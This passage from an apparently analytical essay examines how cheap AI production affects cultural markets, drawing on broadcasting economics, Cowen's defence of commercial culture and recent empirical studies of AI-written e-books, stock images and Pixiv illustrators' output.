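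With three rivals, each channel shows crime drama to about 233 viewers. A channel that switched to comedy would have 200, and one that switched to gardening would have 100, so none of them switches. A single owner of all three channels would gain nothing from a second crime drama, which would only take viewers from the first, so it shows one programme of each kind and reaches everyone. Under competition, nobody shows a gardening programme until there are at least eight channels, because only then would another crime drama attract no more than 100 viewers.

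The single owner's advantage depends heavily on people switching off when they can't get their favourite. If fans of comedy and gardening will settle for crime drama instead, a single owner can reach all 1,000 viewers with one programme and has no reason to pay for two more. Three rivals would also all show crime drama, since each would get 333 viewers that way. Neither arrangement serves minority tastes. Brenner points out that nobody had shown that most listeners lacked a second choice.

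He also objects that the case against competition depends on there being few stations. His main example is WEFM, a Chicago radio station that had played classical music since 1940. In 1972 a prospective buyer announced plans to switch it to rock, and listeners organised to stop the sale. A federal appeals court ruled in 1974 that the regulator had to consider whether losing a unique format served the public. But Chicago had 61 stations, and the regulator found, both before and after the ruling, that listeners had adequate substitutes.

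Duplication may also be less wasteful than it looks, because two crime dramas are different programmes and some viewers will value the choice. *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting* (1999) estimated that unrestricted competition in 135 American metropolitan radio markets caused a loss equal to 40% of the industry's revenue, not counting any benefit to listeners. But the number of stations would have been about right if listeners valued extra programming at more than three times what advertisers paid for extra listeners, which was 4.5 cents an hour. Radio is free to listeners, so its value to them can't be worked out from a price.

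### When a programme costs almost nothing

Cheap AI production undermines Steiner's result. His gardeners get no programme because there are too few channels, a limit that doesn't apply to websites or chatbots. *Market Provision of Broadcasting* (Anderson and Coate, 1999) explains that cost can also keep a programme off the air. Suppose a gardening programme costs 150 to make, and each of its 100 viewers would be worth 1 to advertisers and get enjoyment worth 3. Advertising would bring in only 100, so nobody makes the programme, even though viewers would get enjoyment worth 300. If AI cuts the cost to 5, the programme becomes profitable. An AI system could even make a separate programme for each gardener.

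The old result could still hold for works that remain expensive, such as films that need huge amounts of computing. Works made by the same few models might also resemble one another even when they cover different subjects, and experiments on homogenisation can test this. But if a company can profitably make something for a single gardener, it has no reason to offer her a crime drama instead.

Steiner's model is about which kinds of programme reach the public, and cheap production largely solves that problem. But a viewer who likes gardening may still get the wrong gardening programme, because the pressure to hold attention affects how each programme is made. Suppose an AI system can make her either a ten-minute lesson on pruning, which she would value at 3, or a forty-minute serial about feuding gardeners, full of cliffhangers, which she would value at 2. If advertisers pay by the minute,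 the serial earns four times as much, so the developer's software recommends it. Personalisation also lets the developer learn which cliffhangers work on her. Experiments on product design can show how strong such effects are.

The best reply to this argument is that a rival could offer her the lesson instead. That works if she can find the rival easily and chooses the programme she values most, but not if she keeps choosing the serial at eleven at night and regretting it in the morning. Competition can then make things worse, because a developer that offers only the lesson loses her evening viewing to one that offers the serial.

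Steiner also assumed that programmes don't change what people like. Adorno and Horkheimer believed that the culture industry's products largely determined how people consumed them. If they were right, a few years of serials might leave the gardener with no taste for lessons, and she might never feel she had lost anything. *Memetic Capture* makes this problem central to its case for regulation. The problem also makes distortion hard to measure, since people could be satisfied either because culture serves them well or because it has changed what they want.

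### Whether subscriptions change the incentive

Subscriptions let people show how much they care about a programme, whereas advertising revenue depends mostly on audience size. In an example from Brenner, 100,000 drivers like soft background music but would pay only $0.75 a year for it. Another 50,000 drivers love progressive rock and would pay $2. A station funded by advertising plays background music, because it attracts twice as many listeners. A station that could charge would play rock, because its fans would pay $100,000 in total, while the background music listeners would pay only $75,000.

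Charging a subscription fee also weakens the reason to stretch a ten-minute pruning lesson into a forty-minute serial, because the subscriber pays the same for either. A service that wants her to renew should give her the one she values more. An AI developer has a further reason to prefer the lesson, because it must pay for the computing power used by every extra minute of output. But people often cancel services they rarely use. A developer may still try to build a daily habit, since a subscriber who renews because she can't stop watching is nearly as profitable as one who renews because she learned to prune.

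Subscriptions also cause problems. Anderson and Coate found that letting broadcasters charge viewers can make society worse off overall. A fee turns away people who would have enjoyed a programme, even when letting them watch would cost almost nothing. Willingness to pay also depends on income, so a small group of rich gardeners can outbid a larger group of poor comedy fans. And when a developer offers both a paid plan and a free one with advertising, it still has an incentive to hold the attention of people who can't afford the fee.

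## The case that markets will sustain human culture

People who trust markets with culture usually begin by pointing out that the arts have kept growing despite centuries of warnings from critics that commerce and new machines would ruin them. If that pattern holds, AI will change how people make culture, but they will still make plenty of it and find audiences for it.

### Commerce has widened culture before

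The economist Tyler Cowen argues in *In Praise of Commercial Culture* that a market economy supports many artistic visions side by side. In a summary of the book for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Cowen (1998) points out that most great artistic movements, from Athens to the Italian Renaissance, arose in societies that were rich and commercial for their time. Wealth gives people the leisure to make art and the money to buy it, and a large market can support tastes that a small one can't. Wealth also frees artists from their audience, because a composer with a university post or a day job can write music that few people want to hear.

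Cowen supports this with figures from the United States, where the number of symphony orchestras rose from 58 to nearly 300 between 1965 and 1990, opera companies from 27 to more than 150, and non-profit regional theatres from 22 to 500. Book buying also grew despite television, and the average American in the 1990s bought more than twice as many books as in 1947. *Mongrel Planet* (The American Prospect, 2004) reports that Cowen found best-sellers made up only 3% of sales at book superstores.

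Cowen also denies that popular art drives out serious art. In a review, *In Praise of Commercial Culture by Tyler Cowen*, Hill explains that Cowen regards Beethoven, Chuck Berry and Snoop Doggy Dogg as complements, not substitutes. A contributor to the economics website Econlib (2008) thought Cowen "mostly crazy" after reading an early draft, but agreed with him fifteen years later because digital copies let audiences keep everything they used to have and gain more each year.

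Cowen argues that so many people wrongly think culture is in decline because they compare the best of the past with everything in the present, and because they notice the loss of what they love sooner than the arrival of something new. Such pessimists have attacked novels, photography, radio and comic books. In 1808 Edward Mangin complained that circulating libraries had harmed every corner of the empire where people understood English.

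This defence has several problems even without considering AI. Cowen's count of orchestras and theatres starts in 1965, the year the American government set up the National Endowment for the Arts. An article from the Dallas Fed, a branch of the US central bank, replies that the endowment's recent budgets of $100 million to $115 million were smaller than the cost of making *Titanic*. But it also calls tax incentives for donations the country's most effective arts policy. The growth in orchestras therefore shows what a rich society with generous tax breaks will support, not quite what survives competition for customers. Ruth Towse, an economist who studies culture, told The Boston Globe that most economists in her field "believe in some form of state support for the arts".

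Cowen sometimes moves too quickly from material progress to better art. In an otherwise admiring review, *Is moolah the muse of great art?*, Fletcher mocks the idea that progress helps artists because Keats would have lived longer had he been born later. Cowen also answers the worry that mass markets make culture uniform by saying that people are paying for what they like, according to Healy's summary in *Markets and Cultural Diversity* (2003). That answer works if people's tastes are their own, but it doesn't help with someone who keeps choosing a cliffhanger serial at night and regretting it in the morning.

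The bigger difficulty is that people made nearly all the works in Cowen's evidence. When the market for music grew, somebody had to write and play the extra music. We can't use his figures to determine whether commerce is good for culture in general or for human creators in particular, because until recently culture could hardly grow without more work for human creators. Old recordings are already an exception, since their growing stock benefits listeners but gives young bands more to compete with.

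### Who lost by photography and recording

Cowen credits capitalism with giving the arts photography, cinema and recorded music, which people often cite as precedents for AI. He uses recording to answer another economist, William Baumol, who argued that the performing arts suffer from a "cost disease". A Mozart quartet took 40 minutes to play in 1780 and still does, so musicians don't become more productive as other workers do, and live music becomes relatively expensive. Cowen replies that a quartet can now record those 40 minutes and sell the recording worldwide.

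He is right about that quartet's productivity, but its gain can hurt other quartets. Suppose fifty towns each employ a quartet, and one quartet makes a record that all the towns buy. Its productivity rises fiftyfold. Unless people want far more music than before, or still want to hear it live, the other forty-nine quartets are at risk of losing their jobs.

New technologies have displaced artists before. Painters of miniature portraits lost most of their trade within a few decades of photography's arrival. When films gained soundtracks at the end of the 1920s, cinemas dismissed thousands of musicians who had accompanied silent films. In 1942, the American musicians' union began refusing to make records because it believed that recordings were replacing live players, and it held out against the largest companies for more than two years. It won a royalty on records, which paid for free public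 concerts by its members.

The arts as a whole recovered from these losses. Photography became an art and a profession, and some miniaturists took it up. Cowen says that the number of full-time creators has risen steadily for centuries. The precedents suggest that a new machine can ruin many individual careers while the number of creative jobs eventually recovers. That recovery matters a great deal for culture, even if it does little for a cinema violinist who lost his job.

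The recovery depended on new jobs that machines couldn't do. A camera needed someone to choose the subject and the light, and a record company needed a band. Today's image generators still leave a good deal for a person to do, so photography may be a fair guide to the next few years. But if human-level AI can also do the new jobs that AI creates, we can't use these precedents to predict where displaced creators would go.

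### More attempts, more hits

Publishers and record labels are bad at predicting what audiences will love. The economists Luis Aguiar and Joel Waldfogel used this to explain why digital technology was so good for music listeners. Cheap recording and online distribution allowed musicians whom the labels would have rejected to release their music, and some of them proved to be very good. If AI makes it even cheaper to produce a song or a novel, audiences might gain in the same way.

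Suppose publishers bring out 100,000 titles a year and one in 10,000 is a hit, for 10 hits a year. Cheaper production then adds 200,000 titles. If publishers had been able to spot every hit in advance, none of the new titles would be hits. If they had been choosing at random, the new titles would succeed at the old rate and add 20 hits. If they had limited skill, the titles they had left out might succeed a tenth as often and add 2 hits.

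| | Hits among the first 100,000 titles | Hits among 200,000 extra titles | Titles per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same success rate | 10 | 20 | 10,000 |
| A tenth of the rate | 10 | 2 | 25,000 |

Readers gain in both cases if they can find the hits, but finding them is harder in the second case. Someone who picks books at random would have to try 25,000 for each hit instead of 10,000. This extra searching is called congestion. Good reviews and rankings reduce it, but somebody has to read the unknown books first.

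AI works may well produce hits at the lower rate, or an even lower one. The musicians who got in through digital recording had usually worked hard on their songs, while someone who generates two hundred cookbooks in an afternoon hasn't given much thought to any of them. Books from one model may also resemble one another, in which case 200,000 of them might offer only as many chances at a hit as a few thousand distinct books. Sales records can show whether AI books have produced hits at anything like the old rate.

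Suppose AI does add to the number of hits, meaning books that readers love. Say the original 10 hits, all written by people, sold a million copies each. If AI adds 20 more and readers don't buy more books in total, 30 hits share the same 10 million sales. Each sells about 333,000 copies, and the human authors lose two-thirds of their sales. If AI adds only 2 hits, each book sells about 833,000 copies and the human authors lose about 17%. So the more new hits readers get, the more sales human writers lose, unless people wrote the new hits too or readers start to read much more.

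### AI as a tool for human makers

Whether the extra works will have human creators depends on how people use AI. An optimist can say that a film student who could never afford an orchestra can now have a score, and that someone with a good story but no skill at drawing can make a comic. On this view, AI lets more people work in many arts, as cheap cameras let more people make films.

Econlib's *The Future of Art with AI* predicts that the market will split. AI will supply pictures for minor uses where nobody would have hired an artist, so no jobs will be lost there. Human artists will keep the demanding commissions because AI is poor at understanding what a client wants. Artists whose work falls near the dividing line will probably lose their commissions, though the article acknowledges that the number of such artists is unknown. The prediction also depends on a weakness that developers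 have strong reason to fix, so AI is likely to take over more demanding work.

AI may also allow new kinds of entertainment. Kommers and Holtzman describe AwkwardFamilyDinner, a character on the chatbot site Character.AI that lets the user take part in a chaotic family meal and has had about 20 million interactions. People who watch the AI streamer Neuro-sama pay to influence what she does next. The family dinner chatbot did not take a commission from a novelist, although its users might otherwise have spent the time on a novel.

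Kommers and Holtzman think researchers have neglected the good that such entertainment could do. When researchers test AI, they measure both the benefits and the dangers of its intelligence, but they test its effects on culture almost entirely for harm, such as prejudice or false information. A developer can test whether its model tells offensive stories but has no accepted way to test whether it tells worthwhile ones.

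Kommers and Holtzman propose looking for "thick entertainment", a phrase they adapt from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz. Geertz held that the meaning of a symbol or ritual depends on its social setting, so a bare description misses most of it. Counts of views and likes are thin in this sense. A thick account would describe how a story affects people's ties to others and their understanding of their own lives. Kommers and Holtzman don't settle on a measure, but they suggest looking for ambiguity and for friction, the resistance that makes a book memorable and that software designers usually try to remove. They also suggest asking people about a work some time later, since we may not be glad to have watched what held our attention.

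Demanding work can sell. Supporters of this view cite *Adolescence*, a 2025 television drama about a family whose 13-year-old son is accused of murder. It was one of Netflix's most viewed shows that year, even though it deals with hard questions and each episode is filmed in a single take. Supporters also compare AI companies to coffee companies, some of which compete on price while others make money by selling good coffee and treating farmers fairly.

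The coffee comparison is weaker than it looks because coffee drinkers can taste the difference and read the label, but nobody has yet produced a label for thick entertainment. Until someone does, a developer that makes it will struggle to prove that it does, both to customers and to its own managers, who can easily see minutes watched. Kommers and Holtzman recognise this problem, and they aren't defending the market. They warn that without a positive idea of what AI entertainment should be, the profits of large corporations will mostly determine what it becomes. They allow that a completely free market in culture might be ideal, but they don't believe it is possible, because somebody's ranking system will always favour some works over others.

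Kommers and Holtzman's proposal wouldn't protect artists either. If developers learned to make thick entertainment, AI would compete for the audiences that serious writers and film-makers now have. Kommers and Holtzman share the fear that entry-level jobs will disappear and that fewer kinds of people will be able to have creative careers. But they think AI companies will enter the business anyway, and that planning for this protects artists better than pretending it won't happen. They also accept that stories tailored to each person could leave a society with fewer shared stories.

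### Whether AI would need human culture

The defence has so far relied on what audiences want. A different argument is that AI systems, or the companies that build them, will have their own uses for human culture.

The philosopher Levy (2016), in *The Earthling's Secret Weapon*, makes this case about AI systems much more intelligent than people. He starts by claiming that humans succeeded through cumulative culture, the slow build-up of knowledge that no one could have worked out alone. In 1846 two well-equipped British ships became stuck in the ice at King William Island in the Arctic, and everyone on board died in a place that the local Netsilik Inuit considered rich in resources. About fifty years later the explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters there and survived because the Netsilik taught him how. The British sailors were no less intelligent, but they lacked generations of tested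 advice about clothes, shelter and hunting.

Levy then argues that culture of this kind works best when people disagree. Most of us find faults more easily in other people's ideas than in our own. In a varied group this bias becomes useful, because every idea has both a defender and a critic. Like-minded thinkers tend to talk themselves into more extreme versions of what they already believed. Very intelligent AI systems would face the same problem, so they would have a reason to keep humans around as a source of different opinions, and to keep us in good enough condition to think.

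This argument is unusual because it doesn't require people to be better than AI at anything, only different from it. Levy concedes that AI systems might simulate a range of opinions instead. He thinks real human diversity may be the more efficient model to work from, but admits that this would need detailed study. Because the argument is about inquiry, it offers more hope to a dissenting physicist than to a songwriter. An AI system might also get enough variety of opinion from a few thousand people, which would fall far short of a world where human culture thrives.

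Companies will make these decisions for the next decade or two, so we can consider companies instead. A model can't learn new styles from old works, so developers will presumably pay to keep new human work coming.

AI developers may not pay for new human culture, even if every one of them would benefit. Suppose a fund that pays musicians to make new work would cost $100 million a year, and any developer could train on the published results. If there are five developers and the new music is worth $40 million a year to each, together they would gain $200 million, twice the cost. But none of them will pay for the fund alone, because that would mean spending $100 million to gain $40 million. If they split the cost, each pays $20 million and comes out $20 million ahead. Each would do better still by dropping out and letting the other four pay $25 million each, because it would get the same $40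 million benefit for free.

The result changes if a developer can keep the music from its rivals. A private archive might then be worth $120 million to the company that has it, and that company would pay $100 million for it. The result also changes if the law lets musicians refuse permission, because each developer then has to pay for its own access. Or one developer might become so dominant that it captures most of the benefit and funds the musicians itself. A shared need for the music isn't enough in any of these cases, because payment depends on who can stop whom from using it, or on how few developers there are. That is why News Corp, which owns a large catalogue and has lawyers, could sign a licensing deal with OpenAI, while an unknown guitarist with some songs online probably can't.

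### Whether developers have a choice

All of this assumes that developers will build whatever pays. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, think developers cannot really choose to build AI that helps creators instead of replacing them. In *The future of AI is already written*, they argue that physics and economics largely fix the order in which people discover technologies. For example, in 1886 Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently found the same way to smelt aluminium on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day.

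Barnett and colleagues accept that societies can restrain a technology that has good substitutes, such as nuclear power, which a country can replace with coal. But they don't think anyone can hold back a technology that offers a large and unique advantage. They say AI that replaces workers is such a technology because it removes the human bottleneck. Someone using a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, but robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. The same reasoning would apply to AI that writes novels without a human author.

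If they are right, the market's defenders are in trouble, since full automation leaves little room for tools that keep people at work. Barnett and colleagues welcome the outcome because they expect enormous wealth and medical progress from it. (Their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs, which is a slightly odd thing to need if the result is already settled.)

In *Technocalvinism*, a reply published by the Cosmos Institute, Drago first disputes the historical claim that everything useful gets invented eventually. Mesoamerican peoples put wheels on toys but never used them for transport, and the Romans made a concrete that nobody could reproduce for nearly two thousand years. He also argues that no evidence could refute the claim. His main example of steering is renewable energy, which couldn't compete with coal until governments and investors supported it through the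 years when it lost money.

Drago's alternative is a market solution that he calls a countermarket. As automation spreads, he expects huge numbers of people to pay for AI that keeps them competitive, such as a model trained on one person's knowledge and loyal only to that person. Individual customers outnumber the firms that want to automate, and he thinks they would give developers faster feedback, so these tools could improve quickly. Drago has an interest in the plan's success because he co-founded a company that is building such tools. His argument also relied on the weakness of AI agents in 2025, and agents have become much more capable since. He doesn't claim that the plan is certain to work. It has to succeed early, while people such as illustrators still have the income to buy the tools.

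Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021) had already argued in *How AI Fails Us* that the leading laboratories chose their direction. The laboratories aim to build autonomous systems that outperform people, whereas the personal computer and the internet came from a tradition of helping people do things together. The paper also cites evidence that technology in the United States created new work for people about as fast as it took work away from 1947 to 1987, after which automation pulled ahead. This change is hard to reconcile with the idea that technology follows a single fixed path, but the paper also links the earlier period to strong unions and a government commitment to full employment. Like Drago's example of solar panels, this history suggests that societies can steer technology, but that they seldom do so by leaving the market alone.

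In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Kulveit, a lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, objects that the Mechanize essay ignores the possibility that humanity will get better at acting together. He thinks the pressure to replace people is real but that coordination could overcome it.

Culture should be among the easier things to protect, even by the standard that Barnett and colleagues set. Human-made novels are a good substitute for machine-made ones, and a country that kept its novelists wouldn't fall behind its rivals in wealth or weapons. But nobody has to decide to automate fiction, because a company that builds a model to write software gets one that can also write stories, and it costs little to sell both.

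### If AI equals the best human makers

If AI could write as well as the best living novelists at a much lower cost, readers would have more good books than ever, so Cowen's case would hold for them. Extra titles would also succeed as often as human ones, which is the table's favourable row for readers and its unfavourable row for writers. The tool argument would be weakened most, because a writer who used AI would no longer improve the book, even by understanding readers or clients better. Developers would also need less new human work if their own systems could invent new styles. Levy's argument would be largely unaffected, since he already assumed superior machines, but it would still protect only as many people as were useful to the machines.

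Cowen thought day jobs, universities and relatives with money gave artists their freedom. This point is harder to judge, because human-level AI could make society far richer while taking away the day jobs. Barnett himself, in an earlier article that Drago quotes, guessed that wages had about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence level within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. The effect on artists would depend on government policy as well as the market. If governments shared the new wealth widely, many more people than now could afford to paint or play in a band, whether or not anyone paid them. If they didn't, cheap art would be little help to artists who couldn't pay the rent.

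Paid human work would then depend mainly on customers who care about who made a thing as well as how good it is. In *Someday we will all be artists*, Imas is confident there will be plenty of such customers, because he thinks people who buy art enter into a relationship with the artist.

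## Evidence on displacement: books, images and artists' earnings

If AI is displacing human creators, they should be producing less work, earning less from it, or finding it harder to get started. Economists call it crowding out when human output or income falls because AI output has entered the same market. The cause is hard to prove because sales and pay also change for other reasons. The effect on audiences is a separate question, because readers could gain from the same cheap books that reduce novelists' sales.

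### Three times as many e-books

Joel Waldfogel's research on digital music showed how listeners gain when more people can release songs, and he has since asked whether AI does the same for readers. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, counted new e-books on Amazon and found that monthly releases rose from about 100,000 in 2022 to more than 300,000 in late 2025. According to FlowingData, Amazon said its internal figures show less growth but wouldn't share them.

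*AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, an earlier version of the paper that they revised in May 2026, describes their method most fully. They took the free previews of 48,193 books, about 1,000 words each, and ran them through Pangram Labs' detector, which estimates whether a person or an AI wrote a passage. Multiplying their yearly totals by the share of books that passed gives the last column below.

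| Year | New e-books | Share with detected AI text | Books without detected AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.29 million | About 0% | 1.29 million |
| 2023 | 1.76 million | 23% | 1.35 million |
| 2024 | 1.84 million | 34% | 1.22 million |
| 2025 | 3.08 million | 53% | 1.45 million |

People published slightly more books without AI in 2025 than in 2022, so AI books added to the catalogue without displacing human ones from it. Most of the fastest-growing categories were non-fiction. The busiest month for travel books in 2025 had nine times as many releases as the busiest month in 2022, and self-help grew fivefold.

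Amazon doesn't publish sales, so Reimers and Waldfogel used the number of people who had rated each book, which tracks sales reasonably well. AI books received about 61% fewer ratings than human books from the same category and month. To compare old books with new ones, they project how many ratings each will have after six years. A book from December 2025 had been out for only four months, so most of its total is a forecast based on how older books gained ratings. If interest in AI books declines faster than interest in human ones, the forecast overstates the ratings AI books will receive.

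Much of the gap between AI and human books comes from who uses AI. More than 40% of the books by authors who started after 2022 contained AI text, compared with about 10% for authors who were already publishing. Among the established authors, the less successful ones used it more. In 2025, AI books in this part of the data had 78% fewer ratings than human books. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, the gap shrank to 29%. Even the 29% gap may overstate how much AI harms a book, because authors might use it mainly for the books they care least about.

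The extra releases have not yet improved the top of the market. In categories where releases grew faster, the 200 most popular new books each month were no more popular than before, though lower-ranked books did become more popular. No AI books were in the highest range of ratings in 2023, but more of them reached the upper ranges by 2025.

### How much readers gained

Consumer surplus is the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid. Reimers and Waldfogel estimated it for each year's new books, with and without the AI books. By their estimate, AI books raised consumer surplus by 0.4% in 2023, 3.3% in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025. The 2025 estimate ranges from 3.2% to 9.8%, depending on how readily readers swap one book for another. Reimers and Waldfogel describe the gain only as modest in the latest version of their paper.

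Earlier estimates were very different. In January 2026 Reimers and Waldfogel thought AI could eventually raise consumer surplus by a quarter to a half. In May the National Bureau of Economic Research, which circulates the paper, published a summary, *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), that put the gain at about 5%, or 10% if releases stayed at their peak. It also estimated that readers would have lost 13% if quality had fallen without any increase in the number of books. These figures needn't match the 7.2%, because they compare the whole market before and after AI, while the 7.2% compares one year's market with and without its AI books. Still, the estimates have varied so much that they shouldn't be given much weight.

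The model also guarantees that every extra book benefits readers, however bad it is, because nobody has to read it. But it leaves out the extra searching readers do when the market is congested. If the true gain from AI books is only a few per cent, a small increase in searching could cancel it.

### Falling revenue per book

In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied book sales using daily records from one of the five largest publishers. Their sample was 14,419 genre-fiction e-books, such as romances and thrillers, released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. Nearly all were self-published. They ran Pangram's detector on the full text of each book and counted a book as substantially AI if the detector flagged more than 25% of it.

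These substantially AI books made up 20% of the sample but earned 11% of the revenue around their launch. Books with no detected AI text made up 63% and earned 73%. The rest had a little AI text and earned about their share. An AI book was a little over 40% as likely as a book without AI text to reach the top 5% by launch sales. That rate is far higher than in the pessimistic case, where extra titles succeed a tenth as often as the old ones, but reaching the top 5% is much easier than having a true hit. A few AI books did very well. One sold 80,431 copies in a year for $643,000, and the eight AI titles under another byline brought in $1.7 million, before Amazon took its share.

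Chakrabarty and colleagues also found that the number of books with sales in a quarter grew 19.2-fold from early 2023 to early 2026, while revenue grew only 8.9-fold. These are the study's most prominent figures, but they are weak evidence about AI's effects. The sample contains only books released since January 2023, so it starts almost empty and grows as more books come out.

Suppose 100 novels come out every quarter, with no AI and no growth. Each earns $1,000 in its first quarter and half as much in each quarter after that, but always sells at least a few copies. After 13 quarters, the length of the study's release period, 1,300 novels are selling, 13 times as many as at the start, but total quarterly revenue has only doubled. Revenue per selling book has fallen by about 85%, even though each new novel earns as much as new novels did before.

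A different comparison in the study avoids this problem. It compares books from 2023 and 2025 by each book's total revenue from pre-orders and its first 90 days on sale. Books with no detected AI text earned less in 2025 in seven of the eight genres. This is decent evidence that something had made it harder for human authors of genre fiction to earn money. It is less certain that AI was the cause, because revenue per book rose in 2024 for every group of books before falling in 2025, even though AI text was spreading in both years.

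Chakrabarty and colleagues think AI is the likely cause because of the one genre that went against the trend. Human-written books in fantasy, supernatural and horror fiction, where AI text arrived latest and spread least, earned 35% more in 2025 than in 2023. That fits their explanation, but it is a single genre, and it could have become more popular for other reasons.

They also found that books with no AI text held 88% of the top 25 places in their sample where AI was least common and 63% where it was most common. Part of this difference arises because the number of places is fixed. If more of the books contain AI text, more of the top 25 probably will too, even if no human author sells fewer copies.

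Human books had a smaller lead in genres where more titles were available on Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription library. One possible reason is that subscribers pay nothing extra to try an unknown author, so a new AI thriller costs them no more than a human-written one. The sales data don't separate borrowed books from bought ones, and Chakrabarty and colleagues don't claim that the subscription caused the difference.

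The surge in books came from a minority of the authors who tried AI. The study followed 824 authors after their first book with substantial AI text, and 311 of them published faster than before. Among the 385 who released more such books, 287 published faster. The most prolific published dozens of books a year, nearly all with substantial AI text.

The top-earning AI books shared more of their wording with earlier books than the top-earning books without AI text did. Chakrabarty and colleagues looked for phrases of at least five words, such as "The question circled his mind like a vulture", that appear in no more than five other books scanned by Google and nowhere in a huge snapshot of the web. Such phrases covered 45% of the text in the 50 top-earning AI books, 38% in the 50 top-earning books without AI text, and 19% in novels that had won or been nominated for major literary prizes. The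 figures are relevant to the lawsuits over training data, though they can't show that an AI system copied any particular book.

### Whether the two book studies conflict

Reimers and Waldfogel also followed authors who had started between 2010 and 2022, and found that these authors published more books from 2024 onwards. In May, Reimers and Waldfogel concluded that AI had not displaced them. The latest summary claims only that these authors have increased their releases and kept up their output without AI. This claim is safer, because a count of books doesn't measure earnings.

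The findings of both studies could easily be true of the same author. Suppose she used to write two romances a year and earn $5,000 from each. With more competition she earns $3,000 from each, so she now writes three a year. Her output has risen by 50%, but her income has fallen from $10,000 to $9,000. Reimers and Waldfogel would count her as more productive, while Chakrabarty and colleagues would record a 40% fall in revenue per book.

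The studies also cover different books. The first covers all of Amazon's 30 categories, from test preparation to comics, and includes books that hardly anyone buys. The second covers only genre fiction and leaves out titles that never ranked better than about 1.5 millionth in Amazon sales. This probably explains most of why AI text appears in more than half of the 2025 releases in the first study but in only 37% of the whole sample in the second, even counting books with only a little.

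Reimers and Waldfogel found that the average human-written book was about as popular in 2025 as before AI, which is hard to reconcile with falling revenue. Both could be true if human authors lost readers in romance and crime but not in most other categories, or if they kept their readers by cutting prices. Applying the ratings measure to genre fiction alone would test the first explanation. Yearly records of each author's total income would be better still, but neither study has them.

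### When the detector is wrong

Both studies depend on Pangram's detector. It seems to rarely mistake human writing for AI, since it found almost no AI in books released before ChatGPT. In tests that Chakrabarty and colleagues cite, the version they used flagged 0.04% of human texts as AI and missed 0.14% of AI texts. Reimers and Waldfogel also compare the detector's results with the growth in releases. If all the growth since 2022 came from AI, about 58% of the 2025 books would contain it, close to the 53% that the detector found.

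Small detector errors can add up over a whole novel. Chakrabarty and colleagues split each book into passages and treat it as free of AI text only if the detector flags none of them. If a human novel has 200 passages, each with a 0.04% chance of a false alarm, it has about an 8% chance of being wrongly placed in the group with a little AI text. Almost no human novels would reach the 25% threshold for substantially AI books, so this kind of error hardly affects the comparison between those books and human ones. The basic result, that AI books earn a smaller share of revenue than their share of titles, also holds with the threshold set anywhere from 10% to 50%.

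Undetected AI text is the more serious risk. Some authors disguise it. Previews also show only a book's opening, so Reimers and Waldfogel may count a book as human-written when its author wrote the first chapter and generated the rest. Undetected AI books would inflate the number of human releases and make human authors look more productive than they are.

Mistaking AI novels for human ones would also make human authors look worse off in the revenue data. Suppose human novels earn $1,000 at launch and AI novels earn $500. If a tenth of the novels labeled human are AI, the average for that group is $950, although no human author has lost anything. This error could explain a large fall only if the detector missed far more AI novels than its test results suggest, but those tests may not include authors who work hard to avoid detection.

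### An image market where some doors stayed shut

*Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studies a large website where businesses and journalists buy stock images, which are ready-made pictures for commercial use. In December 2022 the site began to accept AI images on some subjects but continued to forbid them on others because of legal worries about pictures involving brand names. Goldberg and Lam could therefore observe a part of the market that AI was unable to enter, which neither book study could do.

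This allowed Goldberg and Lam to use a method called difference-in-differences. If human uploads fell by 10% on subjects open to AI but rose by 5% on subjects closed to it, they would estimate that AI lowered uploads by 15 percentage points. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as a weak economy, would cancel out.

On subjects open to AI, the number of active artists rose by 88%, but the number working without AI fell by 23%. Total monthly uploads rose by about 4,900 images, while uploads of human-made images fell by about 800, roughly an eighth of their previous level by the study's own figures. Total sales rose by 39%, but sales of human-made images fell substantially. These results are much clearer evidence of crowding out than either book study provides.

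Buyers benefited because the variety of images rose by 28% to 35%, depending on the measure, and estimated quality rose by about 2%. Human-made images also improved on average, apparently because weaker artists left. Zhang and Zhang's market model predicts that the least skilled artists will leave. Each image had a lower chance of selling, so an artist who couldn't produce more of them was likely to earn less.

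Production of pictures on small, specialised subjects moved almost entirely to AI. Human artists were displaced less where the pictures showed people, possibly because the site requires a legal release from anyone whose likeness appears, which is harder to supply for an AI-generated face.

The closed subjects may not be a perfect comparison. An artist who stopped uploading pictures of sunsets might have started making pictures on closed subjects instead, which would lower human output in one group, raise it in the other, and make the effect of AI look bigger than it was. An artist who left the site might also have kept selling elsewhere.

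### Illustrators and comic artists

Buyers of stock images mostly want a usable picture, whereas people on Pixiv, a Japanese website for anime and manga-style art, follow particular artists. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, studied what happened on Pixiv after October 2022, when the company behind NovelAI released an image generator that was unusually good at this style.

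Their comparison depends on that generator giving somewhat different results each time. This hardly matters for a single picture but spoils a comic, where a character's hair and clothes must match from panel to panel. A month after the release, about 22% of new illustration posts were AI-generated, but only 4% of comic posts were. Comic artists could therefore serve as a rough guide to what illustrators would have done without AI.

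Illustrators who didn't use AI cut their uploads by 10.1% relative to comic artists. Those who linked to a page where they sold work or subscriptions cut theirs by 14.3%. The fall was also much larger among the most productive 1%, so Kim and colleagues warn that studies of only the busiest or most popular artists will exaggerate the average effect.

Protest is unlikely to explain the whole fall in uploads on Pixiv. Artists might have stopped uploading out of anger, or to keep their pictures out of training data, even if they had lost no viewers. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which photographers uploaded less when AI developers used their pictures for training. But illustrations on Pixiv also received fewer bookmarks after the release, which matters because artists there turn attention into subscriptions and commissions. Uploads also fell more among artists who mainly drew characters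 from series that AI users had flooded with images. Protest alone wouldn't explain that difference, because artists who opposed AI on principle would have had the same reason to leave whichever series they drew.

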